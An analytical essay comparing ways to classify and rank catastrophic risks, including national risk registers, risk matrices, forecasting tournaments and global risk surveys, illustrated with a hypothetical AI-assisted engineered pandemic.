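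The last test is whether people can rank the categories. They can't sensibly compare "storms" with "technology" if the second category contains both rail crashes and engineered viruses. They also lose track if there are too many categories. Compilers tend to divide well-studied hazards finely and group poorly understood ones together. Risk analysts sometimes call this the lamp-post effect, after the drunk who looks for his keys where the light is good. The United Nations inventory, which has a long list of diseases but only one economic hazard, may be an example.

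No classification is likely to do well on all four tests. Narrow categories are easier to compare, but there are more of them, and categories that follow departments' responsibilities will overlap wherever those responsibilities do.

Morgan and colleagues also argue that defining categories always involves value choices, which can greatly affect the resulting ranking. An environmental agency, for example, can treat dioxins as one risk, or group them with thousands of other organochlorines and treat chlorine itself as the risk. It cannot decide which is right on chemical grounds. The second choice makes the category look much worse and points towards restricting a whole industry. Splitting a category has the opposite effect, since each part may then rank low. Similarly, a government that separates engineered pandemics from natural ones has decided that it matters whether somebody meant to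 cause the deaths. It can defend that choice by arguing that police can stop an attacker, though intent makes no difference to the people who die.

Morgan and colleagues suggest that most organisations first group risks by the events that set off the harm, or by the pollutants released, and then adjust the categories for other considerations. They recommend looking at several schemes and borrowing from each. They would also like the same risks to be ranked under different categories, but they doubt that agencies have the resources or patience to do this and suggest that other groups in society might do it instead.

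According to Lundberg and Willis, the US Department of Homeland Security divides risks by city in one programme, by infrastructure sector in another and by hazard in its planning scenarios. They conclude that no single approach is correct in every case and that the categories should fit their purpose and the structure of the organisation.

### One case for five schemes

The differences are easier to see when the same case is classified under each scheme. Suppose a small group wants to kill as many people as possible. It uses an AI system to help design a contagious virus and releases the virus in several cities. Travellers carry it to every continent within weeks. Hospitals run short of staff and drugs, and then so many people stay at home that food deliveries begin to fail.

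### Sorting by origin or theme

Most government registers sort hazards by origin or subject. The nine themes in the 2023 edition of the UK's National Risk Register include terrorism, state threats, conflict and instability, accidents and systems failures, and the health of people, animals and plants. The main purpose of sorting this way is to direct each risk to the officials who know about it.

Our case fits at least two of these themes: terrorism, because it is a biological attack, and health, because it is a pandemic. If a government had released the virus, the case might go under state threats or conflict. If the virus had escaped from a laboratory by mistake, it would go under accidents. The Home Office leads on terrorism and the Department of Health and Social Care on pandemics, so the choice of theme could determine who plans for the event. It also affects the score, because the likelihood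 of malicious risks is assessed over two years and that of diseases over five. An event with an annual probability of 1% would have a likelihood of about 2% over two years and 4.9% over five.

Lundberg and Willis used only three categories, and put pandemic influenza under "natural" and anthrax under "terrorist". An engineered pandemic does not fully fit either entry. Anthrax rarely spreads from person to person, so a plan for an anthrax attack would not prepare anyone for worldwide contagion, and a plan for influenza would not cover catching the people responsible.

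Sorting by origin does help assessors choose a method. Lundberg and Willis could estimate most natural disasters from averages of past events, but for most terrorist attacks they had to combine expert opinion on likelihood with models of the damage. Their estimates for terrorism were less precise, and for some hazards the high estimate was a hundred or even a thousand times the low one. An assessor who grouped our case with natural pandemics might estimate its likelihood from the history of influenza, which is of very little use for judging what terrorists intend.

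Once an outbreak has begun, its origin matters less for treating patients, and doctors may not learn it for months. The label "natural" can also mislead, because the number of people who die in an eruption or an epidemic depends heavily on food stocks, hospitals and governments. Lundberg and Willis address some of these problems by using origin both to sort the hazards and as one of 17 attributes that describe each hazard, along with deaths, economic damage and others. A register could do the same for our case with one entry noting that the cause may be natural, accidental or deliberate.

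### Sorting by outcome

In his 2002 paper, Bostrom sorted existential risks by their outcome. In a *bang*, intelligent life that began on Earth dies out in a fairly sudden disaster. In a *crunch*, people survive but can never develop their potential. The other two categories assume that our descendants acquire abilities far beyond ours. In a *shriek*, they achieve only a narrow and poor version of what was possible, for example under a permanent worldwide tyranny. In a *whimper*, their civilisation flourishes but gradually loses nearly everything worth valuing.

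The scheme's purpose is to work out how much of the future is at stake. It also includes disasters that a list of deadly events would miss, such as a permanent tyranny, which need not kill many people. It doesn't help much with our case, because compilers would have to know the outcome before they could classify the hazard. If the virus kills everyone, it is a bang. If scattered survivors never rebuild, it is a crunch. If it kills a tenth of humanity and the rest recover, it has no place in the scheme, although it would be the deadliest event in history. The attackers' use of AI doesn't affect the category either.

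Bostrom later placed risks on a grid according to how many people they affect, including future generations, and how badly. Liu, Lauta and Maas object in *Governing Boring Apocalypses* (2024, first published in 2018) that the grid puts every existential risk in the same corner and gives little guidance on telling them apart. The objection is fair for readers who have to prevent these risks, but someone deciding whether a risk deserves special attention may only need to know whether it falls in that corner.

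### Sorting by system, spread and failure

In *Classifying global catastrophic risks* (2018), Avin, Wintle and colleagues classify a scenario by which critical systems it damages, how the damage spreads around the world and why people fail to prevent or limit it. A critical system is any system or process whose disturbance beyond some limit could greatly reduce humanity's ability to survive in its current form.

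Each of the three dimensions branches into groups, which Avin and colleagues set out in diagrams:

| Dimension | Main groups |
|---|---|
| Critical systems | Physical, biogeochemical, cellular, anatomical, whole organism, ecological, sociotechnological |
| Spread | Natural processes on a global scale, human networks, replicators (things that copy themselves, such as viruses) |
| Failures of prevention | Individual, interpersonal, institutional, beyond institutional |

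For a large asteroid, the failure is that nobody has the technology to deflect it, the harm spreads through dust in the atmosphere, and the critical system is food production, because the dust blocks sunlight. The scheme is meant partly to help people find measures that work against several risks. Asteroids, supervolcanoes and nuclear war could all darken the sky, so ways of producing food without sunlight would help after any of them. A government could also use the scheme to work out which specialists to call when a new risk emerges.

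The virus in our case attacks the body, and its effects then reach the health and food systems. It is a replicator that people carry along transport networks. This scheme is also the first with an obvious place for the AI system. Avin and colleagues count wide access to ideas and technical plans as a way dangers spread, and give home-grown pathogens as an example. An AI system that helps strangers design a virus is a powerful new form of that access. If its developer released it without adequate checks, that would be an institutional failure.

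The drawback is that the case occupies many cells of the table, perhaps six if it damages three systems and spreads by two mechanisms. A reader can still look up everything that threatens the food supply, but adding up the cells would count one virus six times. The boundaries between scenarios are also blurred. Avin and colleagues' examples include both a "bioengineered pathogen" and "weaponised artificial intelligence", and our case could be either. They also treat a release from a research laboratory as a kind of natural pandemic, so it is unclear where an engineered virus that escaped by accident would go.

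They acknowledge that their critical systems overlap, and they do not aim for a complete or non-overlapping set of failures.

### Sorting by the stage at which people can stop it

In 2020, researchers at Oxford proposed classifying risks by how they would get past each of three layers of defence against human extinction. Prevention stops a catastrophe from starting, response stops it from becoming global, and resilience stops a global catastrophe from killing everyone. Each risk gets a separate class for each layer.

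Our case is a malicious risk at the first layer because somebody intends the harm. At the second layer it is a cascading risk because it starts small and grows by itself, unlike a giant asteroid, which does damage worldwide from the start. At the third layer it is a vector risk because something has to carry the virus to each remaining group of people. A nuclear winter would instead ruin the places where survivors live.

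Extinction requires all three layers to fail, so its probability is a product:

P(extinction) = P(starts) × P(becomes global, if it starts) × P(kills everyone, if global)

Suppose, using invented figures, that the chance of such an attack over a century is 1 in 10, the chance that the outbreak becomes global is 1 in 5, and the chance that a global outbreak kills everyone is 1 in 1,000. Multiplying them gives a 1 in 50,000 chance that such an attack kills everyone. Halving any one of the three would halve the result to 1 in 100,000, so a planner can ask which is cheapest to halve. The options would include screening orders for synthetic DNA at the first layer, quick detection and quarantine at the second, and isolated refuges at the third.

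This scheme handles overlap well because a hazard normally has one class at each layer. It works less well for catastrophes that fall short of extinction. A virus that kills a tenth of humanity has passed the second layer but not the third, and knowing how the last survivors might die does little to help an official reduce the death toll. Slow declines are also hard to classify, because it is hard to say when a loss of soil or trust starts.

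### Sorting by hazard, vulnerability and exposure

The schemes by origin and by stage both begin with an event. Liu and colleagues think this is too narrow, and write existential risk as

risk = hazard × vulnerability × exposure

They use "hazard" and "vulnerability" in their usual senses and treat exposure as the contact between the two. An earthquake, for example, becomes a risk only if buildings or institutions are in an earthquake zone (exposure) and would fail in a quake of that size (vulnerability).

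They then divide vulnerabilities by how people are responsible for them, using ideas from law:

- *Ontological* vulnerabilities come with being human, such as the need for food and air.
- *Passive* ones result from omission, such as having no defence against asteroids.
- *Active* ones result from negligence, such as reliance on a few staple crops that a single disease could destroy.
- *Intended* ones exist on purpose, such as software flaws that an intelligence service keeps secret so that it can use them against rivals.

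Liu and colleagues further divide the passive and active groups into built, institutional and cultural vulnerabilities. They divide exposures into four similar groups, the middle two of which depend on whether society or nature is exposed. They want to find measures for lawyers and policymakers as well as engineers. They think law can do almost nothing about ontological vulnerabilities and progressively more about the passive, active and intended ones.

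In our case the virus is the hazard. A lack of spare hospital capacity is a passive vulnerability, while crowded travel networks, greetings that involve touching and public distrust of health officials are active ones. A compiler who started from terrorism might overlook these vulnerabilities, but none of them depends on where the virus came from, so reducing them would also help in a natural pandemic.

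Liu and colleagues' table lists AI and synthetic biology as indirect exposures of society, meaning that people developed them for other purposes. But it also lists "apocalyptic" AI and people who want to kill everyone under intended vulnerabilities, although most compilers would call a murderous group a hazard. Our attackers and their AI system could therefore each appear in more than one place. Liu and colleagues admit that the line between active and passive vulnerability is thin.

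### What the comparison suggests

The table brings the five results together.

| Scheme | Where the case goes | What it helps people notice | Where it goes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Origin or theme | Terrorism, or human health | Who should take charge | Two possible homes, with different owners |
| Outcome | Bang, crunch or neither | What is at stake in the long run | Nobody knows the outcome in advance |
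| System, spread and failure | Body, health and food; replicator and transport; several failures | Measures that also help against other risks | One case fills many cells |
| Stage of defence | Malicious, cascading, vector | A layer with weak protection | Little on disasters short of extinction |
| Hazard, vulnerability and exposure | The virus, plus weak points in society | Problems that exist before any attack | Attackers and AI may appear twice |

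For a government register, origin is probably still the best basis for the main categories, because it helps assign each risk an owner, and a risk without an owner is likely to get no plan. Compilers can add the other schemes as labels on each entry. The engineered pandemic could be listed under terrorism, with labels for "spreads by itself", "threatens food supply" and "designed with AI". An official searching for threats to food would then find it along with volcanic eruptions. Labels can overlap, but adding up the entries under each label would count some risks more than once.

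The main categories do need a rule about overlap, because people will add up their likelihoods. Suppose that health officials put the chance of a pandemic at 5% over five years, including 1% for deliberate release, while security officials separately list the same attack at 1%. Anyone who adds the two entries gets 6%, which counts the attack twice. The compilers can fix this by stating that the pandemic entry excludes attacks and reducing its likelihood to 4%. It is worse if neither entry covers the attack. If the health officials exclude attacks because they assume that security officials cover them, and the security officials consider only weapons that are not contagious, then nobody has assessed the chance of a deliberately caused pandemic. Each exclusion should name the entry that covers what it leaves out.

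### Does crossing dimensions reveal gaps?

A table with two or three dimensions appeals to people worried about missing hazards because it makes empty cells visible. Avin and colleagues count finding such gaps among the main uses of their scheme. They hope it will lead researchers from familiar systems and mechanisms to neglected ones, and so help them discover "unknown unknowns".

They tested part of it on eight scenarios: an asteroid impact, a volcanic super-eruption, a natural pandemic, ecosystem collapse, nuclear war, a bioengineered pathogen, weaponised artificial intelligence and a geoengineering termination shock (sudden warming after artificial cooling stops). For each scenario, they marked which critical systems it would probably damage and through which kind of spread. They then coloured each cell by the number of scenarios in it, from grey for none to red for three or more.

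They mainly found overlap between known risks. The most developed example is the one about darkened skies and food. They also identify three problems shared by several threats that need more attention: controlling the spread of dangerous technologies, living with restricted human contact during a pandemic, and making digital systems resilient to mistakes and attacks. The second looks perceptive, given that the paper came out two years before Covid-19. But the exercise did not produce a ninth scenario, and these problems are gaps in preparation and research for threats already on their list.

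The choice of scenarios partly explains this. Avin and colleagues picked ones that were familiar and plausible, and they say the eight are far from a complete list. A grey cell therefore means only that none of the eight belongs there. The combination may be physically impossible, possible but harmless, or a serious danger that nobody has thought about. Chemists could predict new elements from gaps in the periodic table because the elements follow a regular pattern, but there is no comparable pattern linking every combination of system and spread to a catastrophe.

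They also left out the third dimension. A full table would have to distinguish, for example, between a pandemic that results from poor monitoring of animal diseases and one that starts in a laboratory, which they judged difficult in practice. The main groups alone give 7 × 3 = 21 combinations of system and spread, or 84 with the four levels of failure. The finer branches would add more.

Still, the scheme can suggest new candidates if somebody works through the cells. For example, the combination of replicators and ecological systems covers a virus that infects several species of fish and travels on ocean currents. Avin and colleagues mention such a virus in passing, but it is not one of their eight scenarios, though it might lead to ecosystem collapse. A compiler who began with human diseases could easily miss it. As when guide words are used to search a water supply for hazards, the table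 supplies the combination, and people who know the subject must decide whether it makes sense. They should mark each empty cell as "impossible", "minor" or "not yet examined", because only the last is a gap in the search.

A second table in the paper may be more useful to a planner. It maps six remedies, such as asteroid deflection and nuclear disarmament, onto the same cells. A planner can find dangers that none of these remedies addresses just by comparing the two tables and looking for cells that have a scenario in the first but no remedy in the second.

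Neither table can reveal a hazard outside the chosen dimensions. A permanent tyranny that leaves everyone healthy and well fed damages no critical system as defined, so it has no cell, although Bostrom's scheme has a category for it. Avin and colleagues accept that even a full search of their scheme would not rule out surprises. They therefore seem right about how the scheme could help with gaps, but the eight scenarios don't show it doing so.

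### Why a yes-or-no tree always looks complete

Some compilers try to guarantee completeness with a tree of yes-or-no questions. Did human activity cause the catastrophe? If so, did anyone intend the harm? These two questions give three categories: natural, accidental and deliberate. Every hazard, including those nobody has thought of, must fall into one of them because each question can only be answered yes or no.

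This completeness follows from logic alone. A tree with the single question "Is it an asteroid?" also covers every possible catastrophe. One branch contains asteroids, and the other contains everything else, including nuclear war, pandemics and any hazards missing from the list. The tree is exhaustive, but it doesn't help anyone identify the missing hazards.

More questions help only if they divide the large "no" branches into parts that people can investigate. "Not caused by humans" could become "from space", "from the Earth" and "from living things", and specialists can search each of these. But every split leaves a remainder, such as natural events that fit none of the three. The remainder is defined only by what its hazards are not, so researchers have nothing to look for. A compiler can check a tree by trying to name three hazards in each end branch. A branch with no examples may be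 empty, or the compiler may not know enough to fill it.

The questions must also have clear answers, or the tree will not even keep the categories separate. If a pandemic starts when a virus jumps from a wild animal to a trader in a crowded market, one official may say human activity caused it and another may disagree, so the hazard can end up in both branches or in neither. A written rule for borderline cases solves this more reliably than adding another question to the tree.

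### Slow collapse and the limits of a list of hazards

Liu and colleagues make a more basic objection to lists of events. They accept that an event such as a nuclear war could destroy civilisation, but deny that collapse requires such an event. If a society is already fragile, a minor shock or a series of small ones could start a collapse. A list of catastrophic hazards would leave out shocks that small. It might also leave out the weaknesses that made them dangerous, such as exhausted soil, hostile politics or reliance on a few crops to feed billions, because these are not events.

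Liu and colleagues draw on historians' accounts of past civilisations, some of which describe a slow decline with many intertwined causes and others a sudden fall after a long period of apparent stability. In both, the condition of the society matters more than the size of the final shock. They add that formerly separate civilisations have now merged, so a failure that was once regional could become global. They therefore worry that success against the best-known hazards might create a false sense of safety, because the world could end nuclear war and still break down a few decades later.

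Making society less likely to collapse when any hazard strikes can reduce the total risk more than eliminating one hazard. Suppose, for illustration, that there are ten hazards, that each has a 1% chance of striking this century, and that society has a 10% chance of collapsing if one does. The total risk of collapse is about 10 × 1% × 10% = 1%. Eliminating one hazard reduces this to 0.9%. Making society half as likely to collapse under any of them reduces it to 0.5%, and would also help against an eleventh hazard that nobody had listed. A real measure would seldom help equally against every hazard, and against some it would not help at all. Liu and colleagues give the example of a physics experiment that made the whole region around the Earth uninhabitable, where the only defence is to prevent the event.

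The historical evidence is weaker than the logical argument. Past collapses were regional, and in most of them many people survived, moved or reorganised, so they are weak evidence about whether a decline could end humanity. Some of the standard examples are also in doubt. Avin and colleagues cite Easter Island as a society that ruined its own environment and collapsed, but geneticists reported in 2024 that ancient DNA showed no sign of a population collapse there before Europeans arrived.

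There is also the practical reply that vulnerabilities are much harder to list than hazards. An earthquake is easy to recognise, whereas almost any feature of a society can be a weakness under some conditions. A bungalow, for example, is safer than a tower in many earthquakes but more dangerous in a flood. Liu and colleagues' examples range from biological ageing to flaws in computer chips and the lack of a shared language for discussing extinction, and there is no obvious rule for deciding when such a list is finished. Most vulnerabilities also have no start date, so assessors can't give them a likelihood in the usual way. Much the same problem led the UK to move its chronic risks out of the main assessment.

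The other difficulty is assigning responsibility. A transport department can take charge of volcanic ash, but no department could take charge of public distrust of the authorities, and some departments might be among its causes. Liu and colleagues concede that their approach complicates the subject and brings in long-standing social and institutional problems, and they leave open whether the benefits justify this.

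The reply is a good reason to keep hazards as the main entries, but not to leave vulnerabilities out. Many vulnerabilities are specific enough to have owners. A grid operator can count its spare transformers, a health ministry can count its intensive care beds, and a food ministry can find out what share of the harvest depends on one variety of wheat. A compiler could note which vulnerabilities would make each hazard in the finished register worse, and give a separate entry to any that came up under, say, five or more hazards. Broader vulnerabilities, such as distrust, would probably come up often but have no natural owner, so somebody at the centre of government would have to take responsibility for them.

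## Scoring and ranking the hazards

Once every hazard has a category and an owner, the compilers must decide which to address first. Many governments use a risk matrix, a grid that places each risk in a band for likelihood and a band for impact. A matrix is easy to read, but it can put risks in the wrong order, so researchers have developed other ways to rank them.

### How the UK scores a risk

In its guide to the 2026 register, the UK government divides likelihood into five bands: under 0.2%, 0.2–1%, 1–5%, 5–25% and over 25%. Likelihood means the chance that the reasonable worst case will happen at least once in the assessment period, which is two years for malicious risks and five for the rest. Departments estimate it from data and models where they can. For attacks, they weigh the attackers' intent, their capability and the target's vulnerability, and convert the result into a percentage.

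The top and bottom bands are very wide. The top one includes events that British intelligence analysts would call anything from "unlikely" to "almost certain". In the 2023 edition, the UK government justified this by pointing out that all the risks on its list are relatively unlikely. A hazard that only just met the old screening threshold of 1 in 100,000 a year would fall in the bottom band, with a five-year likelihood of 0.005%, a fortieth of that band's upper limit.

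Impact also has five bands. Assessors consider seven dimensions of harm: human welfare, essential services, the economy, people's behaviour, security, the international order and the environment. The 2023 edition gave examples of the limits they use:

| Impact score | Deaths | Casualties | Economic cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Minor | 1–8 | 1–18 | Millions of pounds |
| 2 Limited | 9–40 | 17–80 | Tens of millions |
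| 3 Moderate | 41–200 | 81–400 | Hundreds of millions |
| 4 Significant | 201–1,000 | 400–2,000 | Billions |
| 5 Catastrophic | Over 1,000 | Over 2,000 | Tens of billions |

(Some casualty bands overlap, so a scenario with 17 casualties could score 1 or 2.) The UK government's *UK National Risk Register 2025* has the same limits. They probably still apply, because "moderate" in the 2026 edition means up to 200 deaths and 400 casualties, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK's National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings*.

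Each band's upper limit is about five times the previous one for deaths but ten times for money. If we treat harms in the same band as equally bad, then at the top of band 1, 8 deaths are equivalent to a loss of £10 million, or £1.25 million a life. At the top of band 4, 1,000 deaths are equivalent to £10 billion, or £10 million a life. Economic damage therefore counts for less, relative to deaths, as disasters get larger. The officials may not have intended this.

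Risk assessors also have to combine the scores for separate dimensions into one. In 2015, the UK government took the mean of the five dimensions it then used, according to its *National Risk Register of Civil Emergencies*. A disaster that scored 5 for human welfare and 1 for everything else would have averaged 1.8, below "limited". The government's 2026 guide describes the impact score as driven by the most severe consequences, which should stop mild effects from hiding a terrible one.

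Experts from industry, charities, universities and local bodies then challenge the scores. For the 2023 edition, some groups reviewed a theme, such as cyber risks, while others reviewed one type of impact across many risks. The second arrangement lets a specialist in hospitals, for example, notice when two departments have scored the same disruption differently. But the experts mainly review what departments submit, so they are better placed to correct a score than to add a missing hazard.

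The 2026 register has 95 entries, up from 89 in the previous edition, according to the Business Continuity Institute's *Why Horizon Scanning Matters* (2026). Officials added seven risks and removed one, the disruption of Russian gas supplies, according to the Cabinet Office's *Risk of democratic interference added to National Risk Register*. The 8 linked scenarios among the 95 are probably extra versions of risks that already have an entry. Five risks appear on the matrix in two, three or four lettered versions, such as coastal, river and surface water flooding. Together these make 13 entries, eight more than if each risk had only one.

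### Three entries on the matrix

The table shows where three of the entries fall.

| Impact | Under 0.2% | 0.2–1% | 1–5% | 5–25% | Over 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 Catastrophic | | | | Pandemic | |
| 4 Significant | | | River flooding | | Terrorist attack in a public place |
| 3 Moderate | | | | | |
| 2 Limited | | | | | |
| 1 Minor | | | | | |

The pandemic and the terrorist attack clearly rank above river flooding. The matrix doesn't show which of the two is worse, because the attack is more likely and the pandemic does more harm. Adding the scores for likelihood and harm gives 9 for each.

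They are far from equal in expected deaths. In the 2025 register's scenario, half the population falls ill, 1.34 million people need hospital treatment and 840,000 die, according to the Department of Health and Social Care's *Pandemic preparedness strategy*. These figures follow from the Cabinet Office's assumptions in the online register that 4% of people with symptoms need hospital care and 2.5% die. Half of a population of about 67 million is 33.6 million, and 2.5% of that is 840,000. In the 2026 guide, up to half the population still falls ill, so the death toll should be about the same unless officials have changed the fatality rate.

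Such a pandemic has a likelihood of 5–25%, which gives between 42,000 and 210,000 expected deaths. The attack's impact band allows at most 1,000 deaths, so even if the attack were certain to happen, it would have no more than 1,000 expected deaths. The pandemic is at least 42 times worse by this measure, although the attack's likelihood covers only two years.

### How a matrix gets the order wrong

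Two risks can also come out in the wrong order when they have the same impact score:

| | Likelihood | Deaths | Expected deaths | Likelihood score | Impact score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk A | 4.9% | 950 | 47 | 3 | 4 |
| Risk B | 5.1% | 210 | 11 | 4 | 4 |

Risk A has more than four times as many expected deaths as risk B, but risk B ranks higher because its likelihood is just above 5%. A department could move risk A up a band by raising its estimated likelihood a fifth of a percentage point, but hardly anyone can estimate a disaster's likelihood that precisely.

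Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, analyzed such errors mathematically and found that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, perhaps fewer than 10%. In one of his examples, repeated in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021), a matrix from a US military standard ranks two fuel leaks in the wrong order.

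The Eight to Late blog post *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009) explains Cox's argument step by step. If risk means likelihood times impact, then risks of equal size lie along a curve that slopes downwards, since a lower likelihood can offset a higher impact. Because the cells of the matrix have horizontal and vertical edges, the curve cuts through cells, which then contain larger risks on one side of it and smaller ones on the other.

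Cox requires only that every risk in a red cell (top priority) be larger than every risk in a green cell (lowest priority). Even then, red and green cells can't share an edge. If they did, some green risks would lie above the curve of equal risk through the middle of that edge, and some red risks would lie below it. So a matrix needs at least one colour in between.

He adds two more rules. A risk that grows steadily in both likelihood and impact should not jump straight from green to red, and at the two extremes, risks of equal size should get the same colour as far as possible. Only one colouring of a three-by-three matrix satisfies all the rules. The cell with the highest likelihood and impact is red, every cell in the lowest band on either axis is green, and the rest are yellow. Even a hazard that could kill billions of people is therefore green if its likelihood is in the bottom band,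 because that band extends down to zero and includes practically impossible risks.

Many people who use matrices don't follow these rules. A summary published by the Society of Petroleum Engineers describes a review of papers that used matrices. In most of the papers, the colours were inconsistent, and some red cells were less risky than yellow ones.

The errors are worst when likely hazards tend to be mild and severe ones rare. Suppose we measure likelihood and impact from 0 to 1, a two-by-two matrix divides each scale at 0.5, and the two numbers add up to 0.75 for every hazard.

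| Hazard | Likelihood | Impact | Likelihood × impact | Cell | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minor accident | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.035 | High, low | Medium |
| Storm | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.140 | Low, low | Low |
| Dam failure | 0.10 | 0.65 | 0.065 | Low, high | Medium |

The storm is the largest risk, but it gets the lowest rating. Whenever one hazard on this line is rated "low" and another "medium", the "low" one is the larger risk, so a planner would rank the pair more reliably by tossing a coin. This is what Cox means when he calls some matrices "worse than useless". Screening makes these reversals more common, because compilers have already dropped the hazards that are both unlikely and mild.

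The UK matrix is better designed. Its bands for likelihood and for deaths both rise about fivefold at each step, so adding the two scores gives a rough measure of expected deaths. Within a cell bounded on all sides, expected deaths vary by a factor of about 25, and each extra point on the total raises both ends of that range fivefold. Two risks whose totals differ by one can therefore be in the wrong order, as A and B are, but a difference of two or more is reliable. This method works only for deaths, and it fails in the open-ended bands at the top and bottom of the scales.

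### The open top band

An event that kills 1,500 people gets an impact score of 5, and so does a pandemic that kills 560 times as many (840,000). Cox calls this range compression. If the scale continued in fivefold steps, band 5 would end at 5,000 deaths, the pandemic would score 9, and the death of everybody in the UK would score 11. The top band therefore covers what could have been seven bands, including every global catastrophe, whatever death threshold defines one.

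In the 2026 matrix, for example, the pandemic shares its cell with "water infrastructure failure or loss of drinking water", which officials raised to catastrophic after finding that it would disrupt essential services much more than they had thought. This placement may be right, because the score covers more than deaths. But the matrix alone can't show whether the two hazards differ slightly or by a factor of hundreds.

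Another cell, for moderate impact and a likelihood of 1–5%, has eleven entries, and the matrix doesn't put them in any order.

### How splitting and grouping change the score

How compilers divide hazards affects the scores as well as the screening. Suppose one entry has a likelihood of 6%, which puts it in the 5–25% band. If the compilers split it into three entries of 2% each, all three fall into the 1–5% band and rank lower than the original entry did, even though the danger hasn't changed.

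Flooding may be a case of this. The register has separate entries for coastal, river and surface water flooding, each at 1–5%. If each had a likelihood of 2% and they were independent, the chance of at least one serious flood would be

1 − 0.98³ = 5.9%

and a single entry for flooding would be one band higher. The government has a good reason to keep them apart, since a tidal surge and a blocked drain need different defences. Anyone who uses the matrix to compare flooding with terrorism should combine them first.

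Grouping can hide a risk too. In the 2023 and 2025 editions, officials combined some sensitive risks and plotted each group at the average of its members' scores. A group containing a frequent minor attack (likelihood 5, impact 1) and a rare catastrophic one (likelihood 1, impact 5) would appear in the middle of the matrix, at 3 and 3, where neither belongs. The government's 2015 approach seems better. It said that it paid particular attention to impact when placing such groups, so that it would not undervalue the most serious risks.

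### The case for the matrix as a planning tool

The Cabinet Office calls the register a planning tool. Defenders of the matrix can argue that it only has to identify which risks need a detailed national plan. For that purpose, the mistake over A and B hardly matters, because a sensible government would plan for both. In *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015) take Cox's criticism seriously but accept that matrices can promote discussion and help people separate high risks from low ones.

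Talbot (2018), a risk consultant, argues that risk matrices are practical because they present complicated information in a small space and get results quickly in a workshop. He also lists Cox's objections and warns that users who are inexperienced, biased or have an agenda can produce misleading ratings.

This defence is convincing as long as officials use the matrix only for sorting. It also fits how the UK publishes its scores, because each entry describes its scenario, and a planner who reads about 840,000 deaths won't confuse them with 1,500. The defence fails if a finance ministry uses the same cells to divide up a budget. Cox argues that such categories can't be used to allocate money efficiently.

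A simple improvement would be to print each estimate beside its score, unless the estimate is secret. This would take little extra work, because departments already estimate likelihood as a percentage before converting it to a score.

### Ranking by deliberation

Keith Florig and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University published a different approach in 2001, called the deliberative method for ranking risks. It has five steps:

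1. Define the risks and put them into categories.
2. Choose the attributes that matter, such as expected deaths, the worst possible outcome and how well scientists understand the risk.
3. Write a short summary sheet for each risk, with the same attributes in the same format.
4. Ask people to rank the risks, alone and in groups.
5. Report the ranking together with the reasons and disagreements behind it.

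In the fourth step, each person reads the sheets and ranks the risks by overall concern. They also say how much weight each attribute should have, and the organisers work out the ranking that these weights imply. The two rankings often differ. Somebody may rank lightning near the top but give most of the weight to expected deaths, which would put lightning near the bottom. Each person then decides which ranking better reflects what they think. The group goes through a similar process, and then each member ranks the risks again in private so that the organisers can tell whether the discussion changed anyone's mind.

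The researchers tested the method on an imaginary school, with risks such as bus accidents, team sports and lightning. In a trial with 218 risk managers, rankings by overall concern agreed fairly well with those calculated from weights, both for individuals and for groups. Different groups also produced similar rankings, even when they disagreed about which attributes mattered most. Most participants were satisfied with the process and the result. Agreement was weaker for one set of risks.

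These good results show that the rankings were consistent, but not that they were correct. All the participants read the same sheets, so a mistake in a sheet would mislead everyone in the same way. School accidents also have good statistics, whereas the sheet for a nuclear winter would consist largely of disputed estimates. The method is also slow, since a group with 95 entries would have 4,465 pairs to compare. A government could instead use it only for the top 20 or so entries in its matrix, where the open band makes the scores least informative.

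### Asking forecasters

A forecasting tournament asks people for probabilities and gives them reasons to be accurate. In 2023, Ezra Karger and colleagues at the Forecasting Research Institute, a US research group, published the results of a tournament on existential risk. It ran for several months in 2022 and had 169 participants. Eighty-nine were superforecasters, people who had been unusually accurate in earlier tournaments, mostly on politics and economics. The other 80 were experts, many of them specialists in one of the risks.

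Participants made forecasts alone and then discussed them in teams, first with participants of the same type and later in mixed teams. They could win prizes for good forecasts and persuasive arguments. Nobody can check a forecast for 2100 yet, so on some questions the organisers rewarded participants for predicting what the others would say.

The main questions concerned the chance of a catastrophe by 2100, defined as the death of at least a tenth of humanity within five years, and the chance of human extinction. The medians were:

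| | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% |
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 12% | 2% |
| Catastrophe caused by nuclear weapons | 8% | 4% |
| Extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |

The experts ranked AI above nuclear weapons as a cause of catastrophe, and the superforecasters did the reverse. So even the order of the list depends on whom the compilers ask. Months of discussion, with money at stake, did little to bring the two groups' views closer.

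We can convert these figures into the UK's terms if we assume the risk is constant from year to year. The experts' 20% chance over 78 years is about 1.4% in any five years, which would score 3 for likelihood. The superforecasters' 9% is about 0.6% in any five years, which would score 2. Both would be in the catastrophic row.

It is hard to say which group to believe. The experts know more about the subject, but people are more likely to spend their careers studying a danger if they already think it is serious. Superforecasters have a record of accuracy, but on questions that resolved within a year or two and often had useful precedents. When the institute checked the tournament's short-term questions in 2025, it found no clear difference in accuracy between the groups. Both had underestimated progress in AI. A compiler should report both figures instead of averaging them, since the gap is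 a sign of how uncertain the estimates are.

### Surveys of opinion

The best-known rankings of global risks come from the World Economic Forum, which each year asks about a thousand leaders and specialists how serious they think various risks are. Its mid-January 2020 report ranked infectious disease tenth for impact and outside the top ten for likelihood. About two weeks later, the World Health Organization declared an international emergency over the new coronavirus. The 2021 edition ranked infectious disease first for impact.

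The World Economic Forum's 2026 report ranks "geoeconomic confrontation", which includes tariffs, sanctions and other economic weapons, as the top risk over the next two years. Misinformation is second and social polarisation third, according to 4C Strategies' *World Economic Forum Global Risk Report 2026*. Extreme weather is fourth, after four years in first or second place, but it still ranks first over ten years, according to Outlook Business' *Extreme Weather Still Among Biggest Long-Term Threat, Says Report*.

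A United Nations survey from September 2026 shows how quickly such rankings can change. dpa-AFX's *World Fears Major War More Than Any Other Global Risk, UN Survey Finds* reports that 1,300 people from government, business, universities and elsewhere rated 28 threats. Large-scale war rose 16 places in two years. Pandemics, previously in the top ten in three regions, were no longer in the top ten in any region. The top place also depends on the question, because respondents still rated climate change the most important threat overall.

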